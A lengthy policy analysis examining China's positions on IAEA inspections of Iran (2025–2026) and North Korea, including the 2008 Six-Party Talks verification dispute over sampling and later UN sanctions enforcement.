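The agency's report concluded that three undeclared locations, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, were part of a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned up some locations and given inaccurate explanations. The agency could not tell whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden elsewhere.

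On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, which alone was enough for a referral. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to a diplomatic report carried by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow, DW reported.

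Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law passed by its parliament. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

The IAEA estimated that, before the strikes, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough by the agency's yardstick for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have not verified any of it since. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but does not know how much survived in all. Iran later readmitted inspectors to some undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power reactor,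 but not to its three bombed enrichment plants.

### Strict verification, on a voluntary basis

On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Russia's delegate at the Security Council said it covered every nuclear facility, including those that Israel and the United States had attacked. Two days later China's ambassador, Li Song, gave the clearest statement of China's position. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 5*, Li (2025) said a settlement should respect Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy, ensure that the programme remained peaceful and include "strict international verification under the IAEA framework". He urged Iran and the agency to carry out their arrangement as soon as possible, and announced that China would contribute another 1.35 million yuan (about $190,000) to the agency's work in Iran.

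In the same speech Li opposed snapback, which France, Germany and the United Kingdom had started in late August to restore UN sanctions on Iran. His two positions are compatible if Iran agrees to verification as part of a bargain. They conflict only if Iran refuses, and for that case China proposed only more negotiation.

Only China, Russia, Algeria and Pakistan voted to keep the sanctions lifted when the Council met on 19 September, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A week later China and Russia proposed a draft to extend Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, but it failed by the same margin. China's delegate said the draft was "not about picking sides" and would give diplomats more time.

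That draft is useful evidence because China and Russia chose the wording. It would have encouraged Iran and the IAEA to keep engaging but required nothing of Iran. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records the objections. Denmark complained that the text did not call for a return to full cooperation with the agency, and Sierra Leone wanted concrete steps with deadlines to restore access. France said it had spent eight days seeking specific gestures from Iran, without success. China could have answered these complaints by adding a deadline for readmitting inspectors. It may have judged that the Western powers would veto any extension and that a demand on Iran would gain nothing.

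### China rejects the restored sanctions

UN sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September 2025, New York time, though China does not accept that they did. In 2020 it had argued that the United States could not use snapback after leaving the deal. The three European governments had never left, so this time China made a procedural argument. China Daily (2025) explained that a government could start snapback only after the deal's system for resolving disputes had failed. On this view, the Europeans had skipped a required stage, so Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October, along with the old sanctions.

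The European governments maintained that they had started the dispute process in 2020 and exhausted it. The UN Secretary-General treated the sanctions as restored, and most Council members voted on that basis. China's legal argument is serious, but it is also convenient. The revived resolutions, all of which China had supported, contain inspection demands as well as sanctions, so by denying that they are in force, China also denies that Iran has any duty under them to give the IAEA access.

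The IAEA Board took the opposite view in November 2025, in a resolution again titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board listed the restored resolutions by number, told the Director General to report on them, and asked for the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of Iran's uranium. China, Russia and Niger voted against the resolution, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025), and Iran responded to the resolution by formally cancelling the Cairo arrangement.

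### The 2026 war and the June memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Two weeks into the war, China and Russia tried and failed to stop the Security Council from discussing how to monitor the sanctions, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *US clashes with China and Russia at UN over Iran nuclear issue* (2026). In June, the Chinese envoy Sun Lei told the Council that it "has ceased its consideration" of the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Zhang's *Prudence urged on Iran nuclear issue* (2026). At the same meeting, Liberia proposed a compromise, which the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes as a temporary reporting system run by the UN Secretariat.

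The next day, 10 June, the Board demanded complete information on Iran's nuclear material and all the access needed to check it. The resolution "stresses" that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. China voted against it. Xinhua's *Political confrontation cannot solve Iranian nuclear issue* (2026) paraphrases China's ambassador as saying that Israel and the United States attacked Iran "precisely after" Western governments pushed through the resolution of June 2025. The attacks did follow that vote, but a bombing campaign of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the vote is unlikely to have caused them, though it may have given the attackers a justification.

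A week later the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum of understanding to end the war. A US official read it aloud to reporters, and Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) printed the result. It has little to say about inspection:

- Iran's enriched uranium would be dealt with by a method still to be agreed. The minimum would be to dilute it to a lower enrichment on site, "under the supervision of the IAEA".
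- An "executive mechanism" would monitor compliance, but the text does not say who would run it or whether IAEA inspectors would take part.
- Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was until a final deal, which the two sides hoped to reach within 60 days.
- The United States would agree to end UN sanctions and the IAEA Board's resolutions on a schedule set in the final deal, which a binding Security Council resolution would endorse.

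The memorandum sets no date for inspectors to return to the bombed plants. The truce also broke down, and the two sides were soon exchanging fire again, according to the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. China nonetheless treated the memorandum as the right way forward, and its ambassador used it in September to argue against referral.

### Referral and veto in September 2026

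On 1 September the IAEA reported Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency". Eight days later the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006. China, which had voted for the 2006 referral, voted against this one. Both times, the Board was acting on an earlier finding about undeclared nuclear work.

Li said the American and Israeli strikes were the "root cause" of the breakdown in cooperation and that a referral offered no way forward, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026). "Now that the door to negotiations has been opened, it should not be closed," he said. In a joint statement with Russia and Iran the same day, China went further and argued that the referral lacked a legal basis. That claim is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's Statute, which requires the Board to report any non-compliance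 it finds.

China had more power in the Security Council, and used it. On 10 September it joined Russia in opposing an effort to revive the Council's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later the two countries vetoed a US draft to renew the panel of experts that monitors compliance with the sanctions. China had voted to create this panel in 2010 and to renew it every year until the nuclear deal.

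By then the panel formally existed but had no members, because the Council had never approved those the Secretary-General proposed after snapback, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The US delegate, Jennifer Locetta, accused Russia and China of suppressing reports that would have implicated them in forbidden dealings with Iran. Her government was at war with Iran, however, and China also had its legal objection. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that China agreed with Russia that the Council no longer had any such item on its agenda, and urged members to avoid "political confrontation".

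The veto made it harder to find out whether any country, including China, was breaking the sanctions. It did not weaken the IAEA's inspections, because the experts would have monitored shipments and bank transfers, not nuclear plants.

Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026) reports that the Council met on the referral in late October and that Russia disputed the meeting's legality. In the General Assembly that month, Sun said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons and that force, sanctions and pressure would make matters worse. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, partly agreed. China Daily's *China calls on IAEA to back peaceful nuclear cooperation, diplomacy on Iran* (2026) reports that he said there would be no lasting solution without a diplomatic agreement. But he had also told the Board in September that the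 lack of access needed correcting "with the utmost urgency".

### Conditions for the inspectors' return

On 18 November 2026 Russia read the Board another joint statement on behalf of itself, China and Iran. Sputnik's *Russia, China, Iran Call Dialogue Only Way to Resolve Situation* (2026) quotes its call for dialogue based on mutual respect. *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives a fuller account. The three governments argued that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards at the bombed sites "materially impracticable". They said inspections could resume once the attacks had ended, all threats of new ones had been removed and Iran had "credible assurances" that neither would recur. They also praised Iran for authorising every scheduled inspection at Bushehr in 2026.

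This was a considerable change from September 2025, when China urged Iran to carry out its arrangement with the agency as soon as possible, even though Israel and the United States had already bombed the sites. Now China was endorsing a reason for Iran to wait. Only the United States and Israel could meet the conditions, and a government can nearly always claim that some threat remains, so Iran could keep inspectors away from its most sensitive material indefinitely under the terms China had approved.

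Some of the argument is reasonable. Inspectors would face real danger in a damaged plant that might be bombed again, and Iran has cause to fear that precise details of where its uranium is stored could be used to target it. But Iran could still give the IAEA confidential information about quantities, or agree on a timetable. Grossi had suggested a phased return. Because the statement was joint, China may also have accepted stronger wording than it would have chosen alone.

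### Do the attacks explain China's votes?

The strikes on Iran's nuclear plants explain some of what happened to inspections, but not how China has voted. Inspectors were measuring Iran's enriched uranium until June 2025 and have been unable to since, so China is right that the strikes wrecked a working arrangement. But China cast six of its nine no votes before the strikes, the last of those six only a day before. The finding of non-compliance was about uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain for six years, and Iran first declined to explain them before anyone had bombed its nuclear plants.

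China's earlier explanation, US withdrawal from the deal, fits the dates of its votes better. Every vote in which China backed pressure on Iran came before May 2018, and every vote in which it opposed such pressure came after. The explanation fits the subject of the votes less well, because Iran's duty to account for undeclared uranium came from its safeguards agreement and would have existed without any deal. Chinese diplomats called the American withdrawal the "root cause" in 2021, then used the same phrase for the strikes in 2026. Since China's stated reason changed while its vote stayed the same, that reason probably does not decide how it votes.

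The record is mixed on China's better argument, that resolutions backfire. Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras after the June 2022 vote and cancelled the Cairo arrangement after the November 2025 vote. But it opened two sites after the June 2020 vote, and its biggest cut in access before the war, in February 2021, came during a two-year stretch without Board resolutions. China also knew about the risk in 2006, when Iran dropped the Additional Protocol in response to a referral that China had supported.

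The obvious alternative explanation is that China had grown closer to Iran and Russia while its relations with the United States had worsened. After its first no vote in June 2020, China signed a 25-year cooperation agreement with Iran in March 2021, declared a partnership without limits with Russia in February 2022, and backed Iran's entry into the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the BRICS group over the following two years. By the time of that vote, however, China and the United States had already been in a trade war for two years, and American sanctions on Iran were penalising Chinese companies. Hostility to Washington is therefore a more likely cause of the original switch than the new partnerships, which may help to explain why China's position has hardened since.

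Russia's influence on China is harder to isolate because the two countries voted the same way on every resolution and draft in both tables, including in 2005, when both abstained. Their statements have occasionally differed, however. In February 2021, Russia showed more concern than China about Iran's decision to stop applying the Additional Protocol. China is therefore unlikely to be merely following Russia.

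China could also have registered its objections by abstaining, as Brazil, India, South Africa and Egypt did in both 2026 votes. This would not have changed the result, since the Board's majority did not need China's vote. By voting no, China showed support for Iran and did itself little harm.

The two periods also differ in who wrote the resolutions. China helped to negotiate most of the ones it supported, whereas the United States and the three European powers drafted the ones it opposed. China may object less to pressure on Iran than to having no part in designing it. The votes don't show whether this or the decline in relations with Washington better explains China's opposition, because the group of six powers that used to write the texts broke up when the United States left the nuclear deal.

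## What did China do about verification in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea?

China chaired the Six-Party Talks, and in July 2008 it issued the only list of inspection methods that all six governments accepted. That December it drafted a protocol to fill in the details, which reportedly omitted the word "sampling". North Korea rejected the draft, and the talks have not resumed. The importance of omitting "sampling" depends on a dispute over plutonium that began in 1992.

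### Samples that contradicted North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until April 1992. A month later, it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and plants. The list included a small amount of plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated in a single operation in 1990 at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. Separating plutonium involves dissolving used reactor fuel and extracting the plutonium, which leaves highly radioactive waste. A laboratory can compare the isotopes in the plutonium with those in the waste to tell whether the two came from the same fuel.

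The plutonium and the waste that North Korea had declared did not match. In a Security Council briefing reproduced in IAEA (1993), the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, compared them to "two gloves which don't match". There had to be more plutonium and more waste that North Korea had not declared. The samples also pointed to several rounds of separation instead of one, but they could not show whether North Korea was hiding grams of plutonium or kilograms.

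The IAEA's best hope of finding out was to look for the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but Blix said that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite photographs showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. North Korea had covered one with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees. The other was a building that two IAEA officials had visited in September 1992. Their hosts told them it had a single storey, but photographs taken during construction showed another underneath. The IAEA asked informally to visit both places and take samples. That failed, so on 9 February 1993 it requested a special inspection. North Korea replied that the sites were military.

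China accepted the demand for access but opposed the referral that followed. The Board of Governors backed the IAEA's request on 25 February without a vote, although China had a seat on the Board and could have insisted on one. North Korea then announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 18 March the Board pressed it again, also without a vote. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. China voted no. According to *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* (Whitaker 1993), only Libya joined China, while India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained.

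In May China abstained on Security Council Resolution 825, which urged North Korea to stay in the treaty and honour its safeguards agreement. The Independent reported that the resolution did not mention sanctions, which China opposed. South Korea still counted the vote as a diplomatic victory, reasoning that the North could no longer rely on Chinese backing.

These votes fit the idea that China accepts inspections but objects to punishing countries that refuse them. In February and March, China let the Board demand access to two undeclared sites that North Korea called military, which is about as intrusive as nuclear safeguards get. But letting a resolution pass without objecting is weaker evidence than voting for it, and China may just have wanted to avoid being the only member to object.

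The United States and North Korea ended the crisis in October 1994 with a bilateral deal, the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze but were never able to take samples at the two waste sites.

### A different vote in 2003

The freeze collapsed in December 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered its inspectors out. In January 2003 it said it was leaving the NPT with a day's notice. On 12 February the Board referred it to the Security Council again, by 31 votes to none. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003) lists Russia and Cuba as the only abstentions. VOA reported that the White House named China among the countries in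 favour.

China had therefore voted against referring North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 but for doing so in 2003. North Korea's behaviour was worse the second time. In 1993 it had refused a new request, whereas in 2003 it had expelled inspectors already there and renounced the treaty. The second resolution was also easier to support, because it stressed the Board's "desire for a peaceful resolution" and its backing for diplomacy. The Independent reported that China urged all sides to show restraint, and China still had its veto in the Council.

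Russia had the same veto but abstained. It called the referral premature and said it would have supported the text if the United States had opened direct talks with North Korea. So in 2003 China was more willing than Russia to put pressure on a neighbour over inspections, which has not been true in any of the votes on Iran. China's 2003 vote, like its 2006 vote against Iran, also shows that it does not object to all referrals.

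### What the six governments agreed

The talks opened in Beijing in August 2003. Chinese vice foreign minister Wu Dawei chaired the rounds that produced the main agreements and also led China's delegation. The six governments worked by consensus, so North Korea and China could each block any sentence they disliked. The agreements do not name their drafters. In 2005 the US envoy, Christopher Hill, thanked China for its "leadership in chairing and hosting" the round (Hill, 2005, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher R. Hill's Statement at the Closing Plenary*), which credits China with running the negotiation but not with any particular clause.

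**The joint statement of 19 September 2005** set the goal of "verifiable denuclearization". In it, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes and to return "at an early date" to the NPT and IAEA safeguards ("The World and Japan" Database, *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks*, 2005).

 

Returning to the NPT would have meant comprehensive safeguards, the strongest inspection promise in any of the talks' agreements. But the statement gave no date or methods. The version in "The World and Japan" Database ties every step to the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action", so North Korea could wait for the others to act first.

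The agreement of 13 February 2007 followed an 18-month deadlock over US financial sanctions and North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. North Korea would close and seal Yongbyon and let the IAEA back in to carry out all necessary monitoring "as agreed between IAEA and the DPRK [North Korea]", according to the Nautilus Institute's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007). That July the agency confirmed that five facilities had shut down, and it installed seals and monitoring equipment, according to Kim's *The Six-Party Talks and President Obama's North Korea Policy*. The inspectors could only monitor the idle plants and had no mandate to investigate how much plutonium those plants had made.

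**The agreement of 3 October 2007** required North Korea to disable three plants at Yongbyon, meaning to put them out of action for about a year, and to submit a "complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programmes by the end of December. The United States would lead the disablement work. Xinhua's *Full text of joint document of the second session* (2007) says the disablement measures should be "scientific, safe, verifiable, and consistent with international standards", wording that reappeared a year later, but it does not say how anyone would check the declaration.

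North Korea's ambassador handed the declaration to Wu in Beijing on 26 June 2008, six months late. In *Statement by the Chair*, Wu (2008) announced that the parties had agreed to verify it and had settled on principles for doing so, but he did not list the principles. Kim reports that North Korea declared 30.8 kg of plutonium, while US estimates ran from 40 to 50 kg. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kg per weapon, the difference was enough for at least one more bomb.

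After the parties had exchanged draft papers, China issued a communiqué on 12 July 2008 that finally named some verification methods. Experts from the six countries would visit facilities, review documents and interview technical staff. They could use other measures only if all six governments agreed. The IAEA could offer "consultancy and assistance" when necessary, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Press Communique of the Heads of Delegation Meeting of the Sixth Round* (2008). A working group would settle the details by consensus.

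In less than three years, the IAEA's expected role had shrunk from applying full safeguards to giving advice on request. North Korea also had a veto over every method the communiqué did not name, including sampling. In the 2015 deal with Iran, by contrast, five of eight votes could settle a dispute over access. China accepted both arrangements, but so did the United States. The arrangements most likely differed because North Korea would not have signed anything stronger.

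### What the United States wanted

A few days later the United States circulated a much more demanding protocol. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* (2009) reprints an undated US paper that sets out its terms. Inspectors would have "full access upon request to any site, facility or location", whether or not North Korea had declared it. They could photograph what they saw, copy original records, stay as long as they thought necessary and return to resolve discrepancies. They could also take samples of nuclear material, waste, equipment and soil out of the country.

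This went further than the Additional Protocol, which attaches conditions to visits away from nuclear sites. The draft also allowed only experts from the NPT's nuclear-weapon states to inspect work on the weapons themselves, to avoid spreading bomb designs. Among the six countries, those states were the United States, Russia and China. If North Korea had agreed, Chinese officials would have been entitled to examine its warhead programme, while South Korean and Japanese officials would have been excluded.

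In May 2008 North Korea had handed over some 18,000 pages of operating records from Yongbyon, but it could have forged them, so inspectors needed samples to check them. The most valuable physical evidence was the reactor's graphite, which slows neutrons in its core. Neutrons change tiny impurities in graphite at a predictable rate, so a laboratory can use the isotopes in a sample to estimate how much the reactor has run over its lifetime and how much plutonium it could have made. Samples of waste could then show how much of that plutonium North Korea had separated, and in how many rounds. Together, the graphite and waste samples offered a way to choose between the figures of 30.8 kg and 50 kg.

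The samples also had to leave the country. In the U.S. Department of State's *Briefing on North Korea With Special Envoy for the Six-Party Talks* (2008), Paula DeSutter, the US official in charge of verification, said the analysis was too technical to do on site. North Korea had found out in 1992 what foreign laboratories could learn from its waste, which may be why it resisted this demand so stubbornly.

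Inspectors could not have answered every question by sampling at Yongbyon, however. North Korea had declared about 15 facilities, most of them at Yongbyon. DeSutter pointed out that North Korea took plutonium from there and made it into bomb cores at one or more other sites, which the United States could not identify. The declaration did not formally list the nuclear test site either. The United States also suspected that North Korea had a uranium enrichment plant, which North Korea denied. Such a plant needs no reactor and could have been almost anywhere. Without access to undeclared sites, inspectors might have measured the plutonium accurately and still missed uranium enrichment, a second way to make a bomb.

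### The American compromise in October

North Korea called the proposed access "coercive". It also argued that it did not have to discuss a protocol yet, because the October 2007 agreement did not require one. The text supports this argument, although the parties had since agreed that North Korea's declaration would be subject to verification. The United States had promised in 2007 to move towards taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. After receiving the declaration, it added the condition that North Korea first accept a strong verification regime.

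North Korea stopped disabling Yongbyon on 14 August. Crail reports in *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks* that Chinese, South Korean and American negotiators had been discussing where they could be flexible. The United States circulated a revised draft on 22 August, but North Korea gave no substantive reply. By early October it had shut monitors out of Yongbyon's main plants and was preparing to separate plutonium again.

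Christopher Hill, the US envoy, went to Pyongyang from 1 to 3 October. On 11 October the United States announced an understanding and removed North Korea from the terrorism list. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) summarises the terms of the understanding, which the table compares with the earlier texts.

| | Communiqué, 12 July | US draft, July | US–North Korean understanding, October |
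|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites | Not mentioned | Full access on request | Access by mutual consent |
| Samples | Only if all six agree | Inspectors collect them and take them abroad | "Sampling and forensic activities" |
| Interviews | Technical personnel | Scientists, technicians and managers, at any site | Not mentioned |
| Inspectors | Experts from the six countries | The same, but only nuclear-weapon states for weapons work | Experts from all six countries |
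| IAEA | Advice and help when necessary | Ordinary safeguards on declared material, plus advice | Advice and support |

US officials said they had obtained everything they wanted, but the summary suggests they had not, because it required "mutual consent" for visits to undeclared sites and so let North Korea refuse them. DeSutter replied that consent was nothing new, since inspectors always depend on their hosts for transport and escorts. That is true in practice, but the consent requirement meant North Korea could refuse a visit without breaking a promise.

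The other weakness was that North Korea had agreed to sampling only verbally, according to US officials. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., NK Agree on Draft Verification Plan* reports that Asian diplomats doubted whether North Korea would put its verbal assurances in writing, and that Japan insisted it should. In November North Korea announced that it had agreed only to visits at Yongbyon, a review of documents and interviews with technicians. It said sampling could wait for the final phase, when it would dismantle its programme. The United States had already given up its main incentive by removing North Korea from the terrorism list.

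### The Chinese draft of 9 December

The six delegations met again in Beijing on 8 December. The United States, Japan and South Korea mainly wanted a written protocol. China spent much of the day consulting each of the other five delegations separately. Hill told reporters that evening that the Chinese would try to put together a draft (Hill 2008, *Evening Walkthrough at the Six-Party Talks*). China handed it out the next day.

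China has not published the draft, so outsiders know its wording only from second-hand reports. The South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh reported that the draft referred to "scientific verification procedures" and "international standards" but did not mention sampling. Diplomats confirmed this to the journal of the Arms Control Association, whose article *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* describes the draft's wording as an attempt to find consensus.

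The United States had demanded a verification plan that met "international standards", and in October it had listed sampling under "scientific procedures". North Korea had accepted very similar language for disablement in 2007. China seems to have picked terms that each side had already used, hoping that the Americans would take them to include sampling and the North Koreans would not have to.

Hill said that the Chinese were trying to "amalgamate different people's drafts, including our own". South Korea's envoy, Kim Sook, wanted to replace "ambiguous expressions" with "clearly verifiable and transparent" ones, according to Capital FM's *China draft studied by nuclear envoys*. Japan's envoy saw "many places" to improve. The Korea Times' *China Issues Draft of Verification Protocol Over NK Nukes* relayed a report of another possible compromise, pairing a deliberately vague main text with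 an unpublished paper on sampling. For a few hours, agreement looked close. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 10 December, 2008* (2008) records that one anonymous source told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that sampling was no longer contentious.

The source was wrong. On 10 December Hill said that most delegations had been willing to work with the Chinese text but that North Korea was not. The other four might not have signed it unchanged, since South Korea and Japan were still asking for clearer wording. The meeting ended a day later without a protocol. In its closing statement, given in full in *Chairman's Statement of the Six-Party Talks* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2008), China said only that the parties "evaluated the progress made" on verification and would welcome the IAEA's help.

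### Fuel oil and the inspectors' departure

The parties then argued over aid. The other five countries had promised North Korea a million tonnes of heavy fuel oil or its equivalent in return for disabling Yongbyon, and had delivered about 60 per cent. The United States said shipments would stop until North Korea accepted a verification protocol, and South Korea said it would review its own deliveries. China and Russia refused to make aid conditional on the protocol. A Chinese spokesman said the parties would keep to the 2007 agreement, and China planned to supply the equivalent of about 99,000 tonnes by the end of January 2009.

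In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, and the Security Council condemned the launch in a statement that needed China's consent. In response, North Korea abandoned the talks and expelled the IAEA's inspectors and the American monitors at Yongbyon. It tested a second nuclear device in May. The inspectors had spent almost two years at the site without being able to sample the graphite or the waste, so they left with no better answer to the question Blix had raised in 1993.

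### Was China diluting the inspections?

China may have written its draft to get intrusive checks past North Korea, or to keep the talks going by leaving out the hardest part. Several facts support the first, more charitable reading. Much of the draft's vocabulary came from the United States. Sampling is a routine part of international nuclear inspection, so a protocol that promised "international standards" would have given the other countries good grounds to insist on it. Two months earlier, the United States had itself settled for less than a written commitment. North Korea also refused the text, which it had less reason to do if the wording meant nothing.

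That last point is weaker than it looks. North Korea objected to the timing of a protocol as well as its contents, and it may have preferred to save any concession for Barack Obama, who would take office six weeks later. The vague wording also meant that if an inspector had asked for a piece of graphite, North Korea could have replied that it had never agreed to hand one over, and under the consensus rule nobody could have overruled it. South Korea and Japan saw this problem at the time.

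China's decision on fuel oil reveals more about its position than its draft does, because as chair it had to find wording that every party could accept, but it set its own aid policy. It would not withhold fuel to penalize North Korea for refusing sampling. A reasonable argument for this was that the 2007 agreement exchanged fuel for disablement, not for samples, and North Korea had threatened to slow disablement if deliveries stopped. Keeping the reactor disabled limited how much more plutonium North Korea could make, while sampling would mainly have shown how much it had already made.

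This evidence suggests that China was willing to let foreign experts take samples in North Korea, but not to risk the talks over it. The public record does not show China objecting to sampling itself or to visits to undeclared sites. The full draft and an account of what Wu told the North Koreans in private on 8 December would help to show how far China tried to preserve these measures.

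## What checks on North Korea has China backed since the talks collapsed?

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009. Governments now check the country mainly by searching the goods that enter and leave it. China voted for all ten of the UN sanctions resolutions that built this system between 2006 and 2017, and for a time it enforced them firmly. It has since vetoed an eleventh, abstained when Russia closed down the UN's monitoring panel, and dropped North Korea's nuclear disarmament from its main public statements.

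Border checks can stop North Korea from buying missile parts or fuel, or from selling the coal that pays for them. This may slow the weapons programme but reveals little about it, whereas inspectors at Yongbyon could have measured how much plutonium the country had made. Chinese officials have to do most of the searching, because China accounted for 98 per cent of North Korea's official trade in 2025, according to Associated Press' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit with Chinese President* (2026). They can do it without letting foreign inspectors into China, but they have to turn away business and quarrel with North Korea.

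### Unlimited access, on paper

The new system of checks began while the Six-Party Talks were still under way. In October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. The resolution imposed sanctions and required North Korea to give the IAEA any access to people, documents, equipment and facilities that the agency considered necessary, even beyond the terms of the country's safeguards agreement (United Nations, 2006). China voted for the same demand again in June 2009, after the second nuclear test.

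No agreement in the Six-Party Talks came close to what the Security Council demanded, and the July 2008 communiqué gave the IAEA only an advisory role. China may have supported stricter terms at the Council because it gave up almost nothing by doing so. Few governments can have expected North Korea to obey, and the North Korean ambassador called the 2006 resolution "gangster-like" and walked out. In the talks, China needed terms that North Korea would carry out.

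### From a request to a duty

China was much warier of searching cargo, which it would have to do itself. The Security Council requested cargo inspections in Resolution 1718 but, at China's insistence, did not require them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Security Council Vote Is Unanimous on Sanctions*. China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, said his country would carry out the resolution but "will not participate in those inspections", because they could provoke a conflict. Within days he softened his position, saying in remarks reported by VOA, "Inspections yes, but inspections are different from interception and interdiction." He now objected mainly to foreign navies stopping North Korean ships at sea.

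Over the next eleven years the Council turned the request into a duty, and China voted for each step.

| Resolution | Cargo in a state's own territory | Ships at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | States asked to inspect "as necessary" | No separate rule |
| 1874 (June 2009) | States asked to inspect if they had reasonable grounds for suspicion | Inspection on the high seas with the consent of the ship's flag state |
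| 2094 (March 2013) | States required to inspect if they had reasonable grounds | Ports closed to ships that refused inspection |
| 2270 (March 2016) | States required to inspect all cargo to or from North Korea | No major change |
| 2397 (December 2017) | States required to seize, inspect and impound suspect ships in port | States allowed to do the same in their territorial waters |

Resolution 1874, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms Democratic People's Republic of* (2009), let a flag state refuse an inspection on the high seas if it then ordered the ship into a convenient port. This rule was weak against North Korean ships, because North Korea itself had to give the order. China still called inspections complex and sensitive, and said that countries should have sufficient evidence before acting and should never use force. In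 September 2017 the United States circulated a draft resolution that would have let navies use force against certain ships. Resolution 2375, the version it eventually negotiated with China and Russia, kept the requirement for consent.

Resolution 2270 was the largest step. It required states to search all cargo travelling to or from North Korea through their territory, whereas before they had needed some reason to suspect a particular cargo. China helped write the resolution, and Ukraine's delegate thanked both the United States and China for drafting it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016). The European think tank ECFR wrote in *China gets tough on North Korea sanctions* that China's attitude to such measures had gone from "deep suspicion to clear support".

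The new rules had a large gap, however. Countries could keep buying North Korean coal and iron ore if the trade was "exclusively for livelihood purposes", and the text did not specify who would decide. China was by far the biggest buyer, so in practice it could decide for itself. The Council narrowed the gap that November with an annual ceiling on coal, and banned the trade completely in August 2017.

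After North Korea launched an intercontinental missile in November 2017, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* limited the country to 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum and 4 million barrels of crude oil a year. It also banned sales of industrial machinery, vehicles and metals to North Korea, and gave other countries 24 months to send North Korean workers home. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported in *UN adopts resolution to tighten sanctions against DPRK* that the resolution cut refined products by nearly 90 per cent but capped crude at the current level. Most of that crude came from China. China had thus agreed to severe limits on North Korea's economy while keeping the supply that probably mattered most to its survival.

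### Enforcement on land and at sea

China's early enforcement of sanctions showed that it could cut trade with North Korea sharply when it chose to. In February 2017 it suspended imports of North Korean coal for the rest of the year. Chinese customs recorded an 88 per cent fall in imports from North Korea in 2018. In 2019 China told the Council's sanctions committee that it had sent home more than half of its North Korean workers during the previous year, but it gave no number. China may have acted partly out of fear of the United States, which had been threatening North Korea with war and Chinese banks with sanctions.

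Much of what outsiders know about later smuggling comes from the Panel of Experts, a small group of specialists that the Council created in Resolution 1874. The Panel collected shipping records, satellite photographs and information from governments, questioned the countries concerned, and published its findings, often with those countries' replies. It had no power to enter ports or board ships, but it served as an outside check on whether China was keeping its promises. China voted to renew it every year up to 2023.

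Smugglers evade the oil limits partly by pumping fuel from one tanker to another at sea. The Taipei Times (2020) describes one case from the Panel's report that year. The Yun Hong 8, a Chinese-flagged ship, called at the North Korean port of Nampo at least ten times between February and October 2019 and delivered refined petroleum. During the same months, observers saw it taking on fuel from other foreign ships. The Panel recommended sanctions against the vessel. In response, China complained of "the serious lack of accuracy of the relevant information".

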